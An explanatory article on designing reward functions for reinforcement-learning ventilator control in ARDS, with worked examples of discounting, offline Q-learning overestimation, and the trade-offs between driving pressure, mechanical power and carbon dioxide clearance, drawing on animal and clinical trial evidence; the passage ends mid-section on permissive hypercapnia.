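# Reward design for ventilator control: gas exchange, mechanical power and the risk of the wrong clinical objective

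## The ventilator, the patient and the reward function

A mechanical ventilator pushes gas into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) write in *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* that more than 40% of intensive-care patients need lung support. Clinicians have to set the size, rate, pressure and oxygen content of the breaths, and adjust them whenever the patient's condition changes. Researchers have been trying to automate part of that work with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the actions that earn the highest total of numerical rewards. A person expresses the clinical aim by writing the reward function, the rule that assigns those rewards. If the reward function is badly chosen, a program that maximises it can harm the patient while scoring well.

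A man with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is on his second day on the ventilator. Over the past hour, the oxygen saturation on his finger probe has fallen from 93% to 87%. A program controlling the settings could put more oxygen in the gas, use more pressure to hold his lungs open between breaths, give larger breaths, or change nothing. Any of the first three may raise the reading within minutes. Any harm they do builds over days, and no monitor shows it directly.

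### Settings, blood gases and a stiff lung

ARDS is a sudden, diffuse inflammation of the lungs that leaves the blood severely short of oxygen. Pneumonia, sepsis and trauma can cause it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives a mortality of 35 to 45% in severe cases. Much of the lung fills with fluid or collapses, so each breath goes into the part that remains open.

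The man's tidal volume, the volume of one breath, is 420 mL. Clinicians scale tidal volume to predicted body weight, which they calculate from height and sex because lung size depends on those and not on body fat. His predicted weight is 70 kg, so he is getting 6 mL/kg. His respiratory rate is 24 breaths a minute. His PEEP (positive end-expiratory pressure, the pressure that stays in the lungs at the end of each breath) is 10 cmH2O, and his FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the gas he inhales, is 0.6, compared with 0.21 in room air.

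Four measurements show how well gas exchange is working. PaO2 is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood and needs a blood sample. SpO2 is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which a finger probe estimates continuously using light. PaCO2 is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the same blood sample, and pH measures the blood's acidity, falling when carbon dioxide builds up. Doctors often divide PaO2 by FiO2 to see how much oxygen reaches the blood relative to how much the lungs receive. Before the drop, his PaO2 was 66 mmHg, giving a ratio of 110. A healthy person breathing room air has a ratio above 400.

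FiO2 and PEEP mainly affect oxygen. Carbon dioxide depends more on the respiratory rate and on how much of each breath is left after subtracting dead space, the part that never meets flowing blood. If 200 mL of the patient's 420 mL tidal volume is dead space, only 220 mL helps clear carbon dioxide.

Compliance is the volume that the lungs and chest wall accept for each extra unit of pressure. *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) gives 80 to 100 mL/cmH2O as normal and treats anything under 40 as a reason for closer scrutiny. This patient's compliance is 35. A 420 mL breath therefore needs a driving pressure (the pressure above PEEP) of 12 cmH2O, and a breath of 8 mL/kg, or 560 mL, would need 16, which is over the trial's limit of 15. Raising FiO2 from 0.6 to 0.8 does not change these pressures,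 though too much oxygen has its own risks. Raising PEEP from 10 to 14 might reopen collapsed lung, but it might also overstretch the part that is already open or lower his blood pressure.

### The same decision as a learning problem

To train a program to control a ventilator, its designers have to describe the patient and the available settings in a fixed form. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a European project of the same name, in a fairly typical way. The state describes the patient at one moment using 26 variables, including blood gases, blood pressure, laboratory results, age and weight. The action is a choice of six settings (control mode, rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and FiO2), though tidal volume applies only in one mode and driving pressure only in the other. Each time step is one hour. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every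 state.

A saturation of 87% that is falling calls for a different response from one that is rising, but the two are the same state if the state variables hold only current values. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) call this state aliasing in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, and recommend adding recent trends and earlier treatment to the state description.

The man's program receives a reward after each action. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that it earns 1 point (a step reward) for every hour in which SpO2 lies between 88% and 96%, the safe range in IntelliLung, and 100 points (a terminal reward) if he is alive in ten days. Even the range is a judgement, because a reading of 90% earns the full point here but is below the 92 to 98% that Su and colleagues set as their target.

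The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A common choice of discount factor, and the one in IntelliLung, is 0.99 per hourly step. Ten days is 240 steps, and 0.99 multiplied by itself 240 times is about 0.09, so the 100 points for survival count as only 9 at the start. The 240 hourly points, if he collects every one, count as 91. If larger breaths would bring his saturation back into range for the next hour but lower his chance of survival by five percentage points, the calculation adds 1 point for saturation and subtracts 0.45 for survival.

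Murray and colleagues say that the discount factor of 0.99 in a study of vasopressin, a drug for septic shock, gives heavy priority to long-term outcomes. Whether it does depends on the length of the time step. With four-hour steps, 0.99 would leave 55 of the 100 points after ten days, and with hourly steps it takes a factor of 0.999 to leave 79. Yousuf and colleagues point out that a higher factor can make estimates of future reward far noisier, especially where data are thin, so designers cannot simply push γ towards 1.

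Those estimates are called Q-values. An action's Q-value in a given state is the expected return if the program takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The man's state has one Q-value each for raising FiO2, raising PEEP, giving larger breaths and changing nothing, and the program picks the action with the highest. It learns these values by working backwards from the next state. The Q-value of raising PEEP now should equal this hour's reward plus 0.99 times the highest Q-value in the state that follows. Since one hour changes the total return by only about 1%, neighbouring settings often have nearly equal Q-values, and a modest error can change their order.

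### Learning from records

A chess program learns that a move is bad by playing it and losing. Learning the same way at the bedside would mean giving the patient breaths of 12 mL/kg for a few hours and observing the outcome. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rules out learning by direct interaction with patients because of the risk and the ethics. The alternative is offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of records. Each record holds a state, the action the clinicians took, the reward that the designers' rule assigns to the result, and the next state.

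Q-value estimates are least reliable for actions that clinicians seldom took. Suppose only three recorded hours resemble the man's and have a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg, and all three patients happened to live. The estimated Q-value for large breaths will be high. Because the program always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated, and the backward calculation then copies the error into earlier states. An offline program can't correct the error by trying the action and observing the result. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation* gives the example of a policy that recommends excessive inspiratory pressures merely because they were associated with better 90-day survival in a narrow and biased set of records.

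Conservative algorithms are the usual remedy. Conservative Q-learning adds a training penalty that lowers the Q-values of actions the records do not support, so the policy chooses a rare action only when the evidence for it is strong. Yousuf and colleagues also tried two other methods that address the same problem. Implicit Q-learning improves the policy without using the values of unseen actions, and EDAC trains several estimators and lowers an action's value when they disagree. The team's bins for the six settings allow 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 occur in the data. They excluded the rest, such as very low tidal volume with very low FiO2, which could deprive a patient of oxygen.

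Designers choose how much caution to build into a method, and that choice affects the results. Of the three methods, EDAC had the highest estimated return and differed most from what clinicians do. Implicit Q-learning stayed close to clinicians' practice and gained least. These returns were estimated from records using fitted Q-evaluation, which is least reliable for policies that depart from clinicians' practice, so the pattern is hard to interpret.

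A setting's rarity in the data also doesn't show how dangerous it is. Yousuf and colleagues concede that their algorithms may still propose an unsafe action if it is present in the data, and some questionable actions are common. In the training records that Theilen and colleagues describe, the mean driving pressure is 14.8 cmH2O with a standard deviation of 6.3, so a large share of the recorded settings must be above the limit of 15. A conservative algorithm would not penalise those settings for rarity. The mean PEEP in the same records is 6.6 cmH2O with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the 14 cmH2O being considered for the man is unusual in the records as a whole, though presumably less so among patients as sick as he is.

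These records come mostly from a few public databases. MIMIC-IV covers a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Murray and colleagues say its latest version holds nearly 550,000 admissions from 2008 to 2022. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, give an end date of 2019, which fits earlier releases. The eICU database covers more hospitals over a shorter period, with more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions at over 200 institutions in 2014 and 2015. IntelliLung also uses HiRID, a Swiss database, and its filtered dataset has 12,572 patients and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.

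The data come from ordinary hospital records, which have gaps. Theilen and colleagues report that driving pressure was available 99% of the time in MIMIC-IV and 61.4% in eICU. Clinicians don't draw arterial blood every hour, so the IntelliLung team carries the last value forward, and the PaO2 in the man's state may predate the fall in his saturation. The records also mostly omit why a clinician chose a setting.

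### Who changes the settings

Closed-loop ventilators with hand-written rules are in clinical use now. The best studied is INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss manufacturer Hamilton Medical. As *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* explains, it has separate controllers for PEEP, FiO2 and minute ventilation (tidal volume times rate). It adjusts all three breath by breath to keep SpO2 and exhaled carbon dioxide within target ranges. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the largest trial of the mode, lists an ARDS preset, which staff can override at any time, with a saturation of 88 to 94% and PEEP typically between 8 and 16 cmH2O. At 87% the machine would turn up the man's FiO2 or PEEP. It would not increase breath size in response to low oxygen, because tidal volume and rate follow carbon dioxide, through formulas that minimise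 the work of breathing and the mechanical power (the energy delivered per minute). The mode has no learned reward, since engineers wrote its aim into the formulas and targets, where anyone can read it.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) compared automated ventilation with manual care in 1,201 adults in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Among the minority of patients with enough data to judge, those in the automated group spent more time in settings that the investigators had defined as favourable. But the median number of ventilator-free days, meaning days alive and off the ventilator within 28 days, was 16.7 with automation and 16.3 without, a difference chance could easily explain. The manual care was expert and followed a protocol, so automation might help more in a hospital with fewer specialists.

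Hand-written rules can also advise clinicians without controlling the ventilator. Su and colleagues are testing such a system in nine Chinese intensive care units. It sends an alert when, for example, driving pressure reaches 15 cmH2O, and the clinician decides how to respond.

On the published evidence, learned systems that advise clinicians have reached clinical studies but not routine care. The IntelliLung team has trained a conservative Q-learning model and designed a study of 530 patients in four European intensive care units, in which the model runs live but its recommendations are hidden from staff. The main outcome will be the share of time in which the clinicians' settings fall inside the recommended ranges. Theilen and colleagues state that such agreement does not prove benefit. A program that copied clinicians perfectly would get a perfect score. VentPilot, another adviser trained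 offline, was published in a journal in October 2026. Its developers built it on 3,002 patients and tested it on the records of 1,294 more. *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) stresses that they assigned no patient to treatment under its guidance.

A learned system that acted alone would remove the clinician who might refuse a bad recommendation, so an error in its reward would directly affect the patient's lungs. Such systems appear to exist only in simulators and in studies of old records. Hadweh and colleagues found in mid-2025 that most uses of AI in ventilation remained in research or limited deployment. Chang and Kuo, in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, blame the slow clinical adoption of reinforcement learning on a lack of realistic simulators whose workings a clinician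 can follow.

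## How injury from the ventilator is measured

A reward function can penalise harm to the lung only if its designers can quantify that harm. Since no monitor measures lung damage directly, researchers estimate the risk from the pressures, volumes and rates that the ventilator displays. They disagree about which readings to combine, and the leading measures can rank the same two settings in opposite orders.

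### Stretch, collapse and inflammation

Ventilator-induced lung injury is damage caused by the ventilator's breaths. *Validation of the Formulas for Mechanical Power in Children* lists four traditional explanations. Barotrauma is damage from high pressure, which can tear the lung and let air escape into the chest. Volutrauma is overstretching, in which the air sacs that are still open swell well beyond their normal size. Atelectrauma is damage from air sacs that collapse at the end of each breath and reopen with the next, which can happen more than 30,000 times a day at 21 breaths a minute. Biotrauma is the inflammation that follows when injured cells release signalling molecules, which the blood carries to the kidneys and other organs. All four can happen at once in different parts of the same lung.

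Physiologists describe the load on lung tissue as strain and stress. Strain is the volume of a breath divided by the resting volume of the lung. If 1,000 mL of the man's lung is open at rest, his breath produces a strain of 0.42, and if only 600 mL is open, the same breath produces 0.7. Stress is the resulting pressure in the tissue. Calculating strain requires a measurement of the resting volume, usually from a CT scan or a special gas test. Calculating stress requires subtracting from the airway pressure the pressure around the lung, which can be estimated with a balloon in the oesophagus.

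*Mechanical power at a glance* points out that neither quantity is easy to obtain in ordinary care, so clinicians use substitutes. One is tidal volume per kilogram, with a standard limit of 6 mL/kg. The other is plateau pressure (the airway pressure once the breath is in and the gas has stopped moving), with a limit of 30 cmH2O.

A blood test can measure sRAGE, a protein that injured air-sac cells shed. ARDS patients with higher levels die more often, whatever their driving pressure and tidal volume. But pneumonia injures the same cells, so the test can't show how much of the damage the ventilator caused.

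### From pressure to power

Mechanical power, the energy delivered per minute, combines most of the ventilator's settings into one figure. In *Mechanical power*, Gattinoni, Collino and Camporota (2023) write that they formalised the idea in 2016, partly to work out how much respiratory rate and PEEP add to the total. They complain that guidelines still deal almost exclusively with tidal volume and plateau or driving pressure.

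The formula follows from the equation of motion for a breath. At any moment the airway pressure P has to maintain PEEP, stretch the lungs and chest wall, and push gas through the airways:

P = PEEP + E × V + R × F

V is the volume delivered so far and F is the flow. E is elastance, the inverse of compliance, and R is the resistance of the airways. Energy is pressure multiplied by volume, so the energy of one breath is the area under the pressure curve as V rises from zero to the full tidal volume, Vt. If the flow is constant, the PEEP and resistance terms stay the same throughout the breath. The elastic term climbs steadily from zero to E × Vt, so its average is half of that:

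Energy per breath = Vt × (PEEP + ½ × E × Vt + R × F)

E × Vt is the driving pressure. The peak pressure, the highest reading during the breath, is PEEP plus the driving pressure plus R × F. The bracket therefore equals the peak pressure minus half the driving pressure. Multiplying by the rate, and by 0.098 to convert litres times cmH2O into joules, gives the short form:

Power = 0.098 × rate × Vt × (peak pressure − ½ × driving pressure)

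Another patient also gets breaths of 420 mL, at 20 a minute. Her peak pressure is 30 cmH2O, her plateau 25 and her PEEP 10, so her driving pressure is 15. Her mechanical power is 0.098 × 20 × 0.42 × (30 − 7.5), or about 18.5 J/min. *Exploring the association of mechanical power with mortality and phenotypes* splits the total into three parts. For her, PEEP accounts for 8.2 J/min, stretching for 6.2 and airway resistance for 4.1.

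Respiratory rate has more influence than the short form of the equation shows. If the share of each cycle spent breathing in stays the same, a faster rate shortens each inhalation, so the gas has to flow faster and the peak pressure rises. The fuller equation in *Predictors of VILI risk* shows this because rate appears in it twice.

The short form also assumes volume control with a constant flow. A program that can switch control modes, as IntelliLung's can, would need a different equation for pressure control.

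### Two simpler measures

Driving pressure is plateau pressure minus PEEP, or tidal volume divided by compliance. It has a physical rationale that tidal volume per kilogram lacks, because compliance falls as the open part of the lung shrinks, whereas predicted body weight reflects the size of the patient's lung when healthy. Amato and colleagues (2015) argue in *Driving pressure and survival in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* that ARDS shrinks the open lung more than it stiffens it. On that view, driving pressure is a rough bedside estimate of strain.

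Driving pressure does not account for respiratory rate. The index 4 × driving pressure + respiratory rate does, and it weights one extra cmH2O the same as four extra breaths a minute. It still omits PEEP and airway resistance, which mechanical power includes. All three measures require a plateau pressure, which staff usually obtain by pausing the ventilator at the end of inspiration. This may be one reason driving pressure is so often missing from the eICU records.

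The table compares the woman with the man from the previous section, then shows two possible results of raising his PEEP. Every peak pressure includes an assumed 5 cmH2O from resistance.

| Patient and settings (420 mL breaths) | Driving pressure (cmH2O) | 4 × driving pressure + rate | Power (J/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman: rate 20, PEEP 10, compliance 28 | 15 | 80 | 18.5 |
| Man: rate 24, PEEP 10, compliance 35 | 12 | 72 | 20.7 |
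| Man: PEEP 14, compliance still 35 | 12 | 72 | 24.7 |
| Man: PEEP 14, compliance up to 42 | 10 | 64 | 23.7 |

The woman's risk is higher than the man's when measured by driving pressure or the index, but lower when measured by power. In the last row, the extra PEEP has reopened some of the man's lung, so each breath needs less driving pressure, but mechanical power is 3 J/min higher than before. A penalty on power would discourage this increase in PEEP, while a penalty on driving pressure would encourage it.

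### Evidence from animals

The clearest evidence that breathing rate affects injury comes from healthy piglets. Collino and colleagues (2019), in *Positive end-expiratory pressure and mechanical power*, report that in their laboratory's earlier experiments a tidal volume that filled the lungs to capacity was lethal at 15 breaths a minute but did no major damage at 6.

The rate experiment, published in 2016, began with 15 piglets of about 21 kg. All received breaths of about 38 mL/kg without PEEP, at 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 breaths a minute, for up to 54 hours. Mechanical power rose elevenfold as the rate rose fivefold, because the flow rose too. CT scans showed mostly isolated patches of damage at powers up to about 12 J/min, but above that, fluid spread through the whole lung in every animal.

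The investigators then ventilated nine more piglets at 35 breaths a minute. Four received breaths of 11 mL/kg, at a mechanical power of about 8 J/min, and their lungs gained 20 g on average. Five received 22 mL/kg, at about 22 J/min, and their lungs gained 412 g. Neither tidal volume had been lethal at 15 breaths a minute in earlier work, which supports the idea that volume and rate contribute to injury together. This comparison can't separate the effect of power from that of tidal volume, because the group with more power also had breaths twice as large.

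*Mechanical power of ventilation and driving pressure* describes a comparison of two ventilation strategies. One used large breaths with a driving pressure of 29 cmH2O, and the other used 40 breaths a minute with a driving pressure of 9 cmH2O. The lung damage was equally severe after 48 hours, which is harder to explain by driving pressure alone.

### Evidence from patients

Amato and colleagues pooled the individual records of 3,562 ARDS patients from nine randomised trials. The trials compared tidal volumes or levels of PEEP, and none explicitly targeted driving pressure. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, blood acidity and oxygenation at entry, each additional 7 cmH2O of driving pressure on the first day was associated with a 41% higher risk of dying in hospital within 60 days (95% confidence interval 31 to 51%). Once driving pressure was in the model, tidal volume per kilogram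 added almost nothing to the prediction of death.

The team also used mediation analysis to test whether the treatments in those trials had saved lives by lowering driving pressure. This method divides a treatment's effect into the part that acts through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Changes in driving pressure accounted for 75% of the survival benefit in the tidal volume trials and 45% in the PEEP trials. The analysis did not find that changes in tidal volume or PEEP explained the benefit.

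This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation because patients were randomly assigned to treatments. However, which patients' driving pressure then fell was not randomized, and Amato and colleagues state that only a direct trial could establish cause. Stephen Loring and Atul Malhotra were cautious in the accompanying editorial, which MDedge reported in *Premature to start resetting ventilators* (2015).

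The most cited clinical study of mechanical power is *Mechanical power of ventilation is associated with mortality in critically ill patients* (Serpa Neto, Deliberato and colleagues, 2018). It covers 8,207 people from eICU and an earlier version of MIMIC who spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Median power on the second day was 21.4 J/min in MIMIC and 16.0 J/min in eICU. The risk of death rose consistently above 17 J/min, which both the man and the woman exceed. Even among patients with low tidal volumes, high power was associated with 1.7 times the odds of dying in hospital. *Management of severe acute respiratory distress syndrome*, a clinical primer, describes these patients as having ARDS, but they were selected by time on the ventilator, so the threshold comes from a much more mixed group.

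Costa, Slutsky and colleagues (2021), in *Ventilatory variables and mechanical power in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome*, compared these measures in 4,549 ARDS patients from six randomised trials and one large observational cohort. Driving pressure, respiratory rate and mechanical power each predicted death. One cmH2O of driving pressure had about four times the effect of one breath a minute, so the index multiplies driving pressure by 4. A model with only driving pressure and respiratory rate predicted death as well as mechanical power did.

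The average power in these patients was 0.32 J/min per kilogram of predicted weight. The piglets' threshold of 12 J/min is about 0.57 J/min per kilogram of actual weight, and it includes only the energy that reaches the lung, not the chest wall. The 12 J/min threshold therefore can't serve as a limit for patients.

*Revisiting ventilator-induced lung injury*, a 2026 review, calls power a more reliable predictor of injury than tidal volume or driving pressure alone. That may be right, since power also includes respiratory rate. But someone designing a reward needs to compare power with driving pressure and rate combined, and Costa and colleagues found no advantage for power in that comparison. The weight of 4 on driving pressure isn't fixed. Papoutsi, Gkirgkiris and colleagues (2026), in *Relative contribution of driving pressure and respiratory rate to mortality in ARDS*, report that the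 balance between driving pressure and rate depends on the patient's age.

Not every cohort shows a link between these measures and death. *Mechanical power is not associated with mortality in COVID-19 mechanically ventilated patients* followed 799 people in 50 Spanish intensive care units. Their median mechanical power was 24.3 J/min at the start of ventilation, and neither mechanical power nor any of its components predicted death within 90 days. In a cohort of 2,851 ARDS patients, *Time-varying intensity of ventilatory inefficiency and mortality* reports no significant difference in first-day driving pressure between those who lived and those who died. That comparison does not adjust for age or illness, so it is weaker evidence than Amato's result.

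Outside ARDS, the evidence for driving pressure is even weaker. *Bedside Assessment of PEEP-Induced Volume and Mechanical Power in Mechanically Ventilated Adults* cites one study in which tidal volume predicted death and driving pressure did not, and another in which driving pressure predicted death only in patients with poor oxygenation.

### Whether lowering power would save lives

The argument for keeping mechanical power low is roughly that energy from the ventilator damages lung tissue, and that the power calculated from airway readings tracks the energy that reaches the tissue. On this argument, patients with higher calculated power die more often because of that damage, so settings that lower the calculated power will prevent deaths.

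The claim that energy damages tissue rests on the animal work and on an analogy with metal fatigue, in which repeated loading above some threshold produces tiny fractures. In the lung, these would occur in the mesh of fibres that holds the air sacs together, and the fragments could set off inflammation. Nobody gives patients the 38 mL/kg breaths used in the animal work, but defenders of mechanical power argue that so little of a severely ill lung is open that an ordinary breath may strain it as much as a huge breath strains a healthy one. This is plausible for the worst cases and is why strain matters more than volume, but it doesn't show where the threshold lies in a person.

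Researchers disagree more about whether the airway figure tracks the energy that does the harm, mainly because of PEEP. PEEP supplies 44% of the woman's power, but clinicians use it to protect the lung by keeping air sacs from collapsing. Collino and colleagues acknowledge this tension. *Potentially modifiable factors contributing to outcome from acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2016), from the international LUNG SAFE study, links higher PEEP with better survival. Amato's team compared groups with similar driving pressures and found that those with higher PEEP, and therefore higher plateau pressure, died no more often.

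Supporters of the PEEP term reply that a lung already inflated at the start of a breath is closer to its limit. In *Bedside Assessment*, for example, raising patients' PEEP markedly increased the gas held in their lungs but hardly changed driving pressure. Both sides may be describing real effects, but a term that always rises with PEEP can't represent both.

One response is to change the definition of mechanical power. In an abstract for the *40th International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, Schaefer, Loring and colleagues (2020) propose three alternatives to the usual calculation. The first leaves out PEEP, the second uses only the pressure across the lung, which excludes energy spent on moving the chest wall, and the third does both. The choice can reverse a conclusion. When the higher PEEP reopens the man's lung, his power rises from 20.7 to 23.7 J/min under the standard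 formula but falls from 10.9 to 9.9 J/min with PEEP left out.

Power also doesn't account for how much lung shares the energy. Twenty joules a minute spread through a nearly healthy lung puts less energy into each part of the lung than the same amount concentrated in a third of it. Dividing power by compliance, a rough measure of how much lung is open, is enough to make the woman's value higher than the man's again. Costa's team divided by predicted body weight, which can't correct for lung lost to disease.

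*Mechanical power ratio threshold for ventilator-induced lung injury* offers another fix, dividing a subject's power by the value expected in health. This ratio makes it easier to compare subjects of different sizes. In 82 healthy pigs, the threshold for injury was 4.5 times the expected power. But the expected value comes from normal lungs, so it would be the same for two patients of the same build even if one had lost half of his open lung.

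Mechanical power is harder to measure when the patient is also breathing on his own. If sedation lightens and he starts to pull in air, his muscles stretch the lung from outside. The airway pressure may stay flat or even drop while the lung stretches further, and the formula would then show less power. *Impact of extended lung protection during mechanical ventilation on lung recovery* describes the driving pressure that patients generate this way as hidden. *Recent advances in cardiorespiratory monitoring in acute respiratory distress syndrome patients* specifies that power should be assessed when the patient is passive, making no breathing effort, and recommends oesophageal pressure as an additional guide.

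Researchers often deal with this by studying only the early, heavily sedated period. *Associations of mechanical power, ventilatory ratio, and other respiratory indices with mortality* used settings from the first 12 hours, but notes that some patients may still have been making small breathing efforts. A program that controls a ventilator for ten days also has to work after the first 12 hours, and routine hospital records seldom include oesophageal pressure.

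Even a perfect measurement of power wouldn't show that power causes the deaths. Suppose the man's pneumonia worsens and his compliance drops from 35 to 25. With every setting unchanged, his driving pressure rises from 12 to about 17 and his power from 20.7 to 23.1 J/min. The disease has raised both his power and his risk of dying. Clinicians also give sicker patients more PEEP and faster rates, which raises power further. Statistical adjustment removes some of this confounding by indication, depending on how well the records capture how ill each patient was. The ARDS primer says it is unclear whether high power in severe cases causes further injury or merely accompanies it.

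Two sources of evidence best answer the concern about severity of illness. In the piglets, the investigators set the respiratory rate, so severity can't explain the result. In the trials that Amato's team pooled, the mediation analysis adjusted for initial lung stiffness. Neither source is a trial that randomly assigned patients to more or less power. Advocates of the measure also have doubts. Vasques, Duscio and colleagues (2018), including Gattinoni, answer the question in their title, *Is the mechanical power the final word on ventilator-induced lung injury?*, with "we are not sure".

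### Trials that tried to lower the numbers

Randomised trials that targeted driving pressure have so far shown little benefit. The STAMINA trial, published online as *Effect of a driving pressure-limiting strategy* (2024) and in print in March 2025, enrolled patients with ARDS caused by pneumonia. In one group, clinicians set PEEP at the level that gave the best compliance and adjusted tidal volume to limit driving pressure. In the other, they followed a standard low-PEEP table. Enrolment slowed, and the trial stopped after 214 patients. The driving-pressure group averaged 6 ventilator-free days and the low-PEEP group averaged 7, a difference easily explained by chance.

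However, driving pressure differed between the groups by only 0.7 cmH2O. If Amato's estimate is exactly right, a gap that small would change the risk of death by about 3%, and 198 analysed patients are far too few to detect that. The trial shows how hard it is to lower driving pressure below what good standard care already achieves, but it provides very little evidence on whether a larger reduction would help.

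Elfeky, Boulton, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive ventilatory strategies that target ultra-low tidal volumes*, combined STAMINA with four other driving-pressure trials, for a total of 541 patients. The relative risk of death at 28 days was 1.10, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.50, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% lower risk of death to a 50% higher one. Across these trials, the strategies also did not reduce driving pressure or power. In July 2026 the first peer reviewer did not approve the review, but its main finding of great uncertainty is hard to dispute given such a wide interval.

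In the same review, ultra-low tidal volumes (4 mL/kg or less) reduced mechanical power but not deaths (relative risk 1.11, interval 0.97 to 1.28). Some patients in those trials were on external circuits that remove carbon dioxide from the blood or add oxygen to it, which carry a risk of bleeding, and others did not have ARDS. Lower power could have had a benefit that was cancelled out. But a control program must also lower power by some particular means, so it would face the same difficulty.

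Larger trials should be more informative. *Precision ventilation to reduce ventilator-caused lung injury* describes PREVENT VILI, a phase III trial in moderate or severe ARDS that keeps driving pressure at or below 12 cmH2O and sets PEEP using the pressure across the lung. Veeva's *Driving pressure guided tidal volume ventilation in the acute respiratory distress syndrome* lists a 750-patient trial that adjusts tidal volume between 4 and 10 mL/kg to reach a driving pressure of 12 to 14 cmH2O. Under that protocol, the man's breaths could grow from 420 to 490 mL. Neither trial sets a target for mechanical power, but Haudebourg, Tuffet and colleagues (2022) found in *Driving pressure-guided ventilation decreases the mechanical power* that choosing tidal volume by driving pressure lowers power compared with choosing it by body weight.

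## Why good blood gases and a protected lung conflict

Tiny, infrequent breaths would put hardly any load on the lungs, but the patient would die of acidosis and lack of oxygen. Breaths big and frequent enough to produce normal blood gases may injure a diseased lung. Whoever writes a reward function has to decide how to trade normal blood gases against lung protection. This trade-off is simple enough to calculate for carbon dioxide, but for oxygen it also involves the heart.

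### Carbon dioxide and the size of the breath

The body makes carbon dioxide all the time, and the lungs clear it only with the part of each breath that gets past the dead space. Once the patient has settled on a given set of ventilator settings:

PaCO2 = 0.863 × CO2 production ÷ (rate × (tidal volume − dead space))

Carbon dioxide production is in mL/min, the two volumes are in litres and PaCO2 is in mmHg. Physiologists express carbon dioxide production as a volume of cold, dry gas, and the factor of 0.863 converts between that and the warm, moist gas in the lungs. Doubling the rate halves PaCO2, but doubling the tidal volume more than halves it, because the dead space is the same for a large breath as for a small one.

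A third example patient has a predicted weight of 70 kg, produces 200 mL of carbon dioxide a minute and has 150 mL of dead space. Compliance is 30 mL/cmH2O, PEEP is 10 cmH2O, and pushing gas through the airways takes another 5 cmH2O. The table gives the breathing rate that holds PaCO2 at 40 mmHg, a normal value, for breaths of 6, 5 and 4 mL/kg.

| Tidal volume (L) | Rate (breaths/min) | Driving pressure (cmH2O) | Power (J/min) | 4 × driving pressure + rate |
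|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 16 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 72 |
| 0.35 | 22 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 68 |
| 0.28 | 33 | 9.3 | 17.9 | 71 |

Going from the largest breath to the smallest cuts the tidal volume by a third, but the volume available for gas exchange falls from 270 to 130 mL, so the rate has to double. Each small breath takes less energy (0.54 J instead of 0.91 J), but there are twice as many of them, and more of the gas only moves in and out of dead space. Power therefore rises by nearly a quarter, even though driving pressure falls by a third.

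PaCO2 is the same in every row, but driving pressure is lowest at a tidal volume of 0.28 L, power at 0.42 L and the combined index at 0.35 L. Three programs that held PaCO2 at 40 mmHg while each minimising a different measure would therefore choose three different tidal volumes for this patient. However, the index varies by only 4 points across the rows, equivalent to 1 cmH2O of driving pressure.

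A program that minimised power alone would go beyond the top row to breaths of about 0.55 L, nearly 8 mL/kg, at 11 a minute, where power is lowest for this patient. Driving pressure would then be 18 cmH2O, well over the usual limit of 15, and power would be only 0.4 J/min lower than with breaths of 0.42 L.

The calculation leaves out several effects. It keeps the resistive pressure at 5 cmH2O, although faster breathing usually raises it. If inhalation took the same share of each cycle in every row, the resistive pressure in the bottom row would be about 6.9 cmH2O and the power 19.7 J/min, so the table understates the power of small, fast breaths. At 33 breaths a minute, each cycle lasts 1.8 seconds, and some patients can't empty their lungs in the time left for breathing out. The trapped gas then acts as extra PEEP. Compliance and dead space also change with breath size and PEEP, and fever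 raises carbon dioxide production.

Dead space varies a lot between patients and largely determines how small a breath can be. The man with the falling saturation has 200 mL of dead space. If he also produces 200 mL of carbon dioxide a minute, he would need 54 breaths of 280 mL each minute to hold his PaCO2 at 40 mmHg, which is not a realistic setting for an adult with stiff lungs.

### Letting carbon dioxide rise

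The high rates in the table come from targeting a PaCO2 of 40. Permissive hypercapnia means letting PaCO2 rise above normal so that breaths can stay small and reasonably slow. With breaths of 0.35 L, accepting a PaCO2 of 60 lowers the third patient's rate from 22 to 14 and cuts the power by a third, from 15.4 to 10.3 J/min. Driving pressure stays at 11.7 cmH2O.

The higher PaCO2 also changes which breath looks safest. At 60 mmHg, the index is 67 for breaths of 0.42 L, 61 for 0.35 L and 59 for 0.28 L, so the smallest breath now has the lowest score. A designer who fixes a carbon dioxide target therefore also influences the choice of tidal volume, perhaps without meaning to.

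The drawback is that the extra CO2 makes the blood more acidic. In someone with normal bicarbonate, the blood's main buffer, a rise in PaCO2 from 40 to 60 mmHg lowers pH from 7.40 to about 7.25. Over the following days the kidneys retain bicarbonate, which partly restores the pH.

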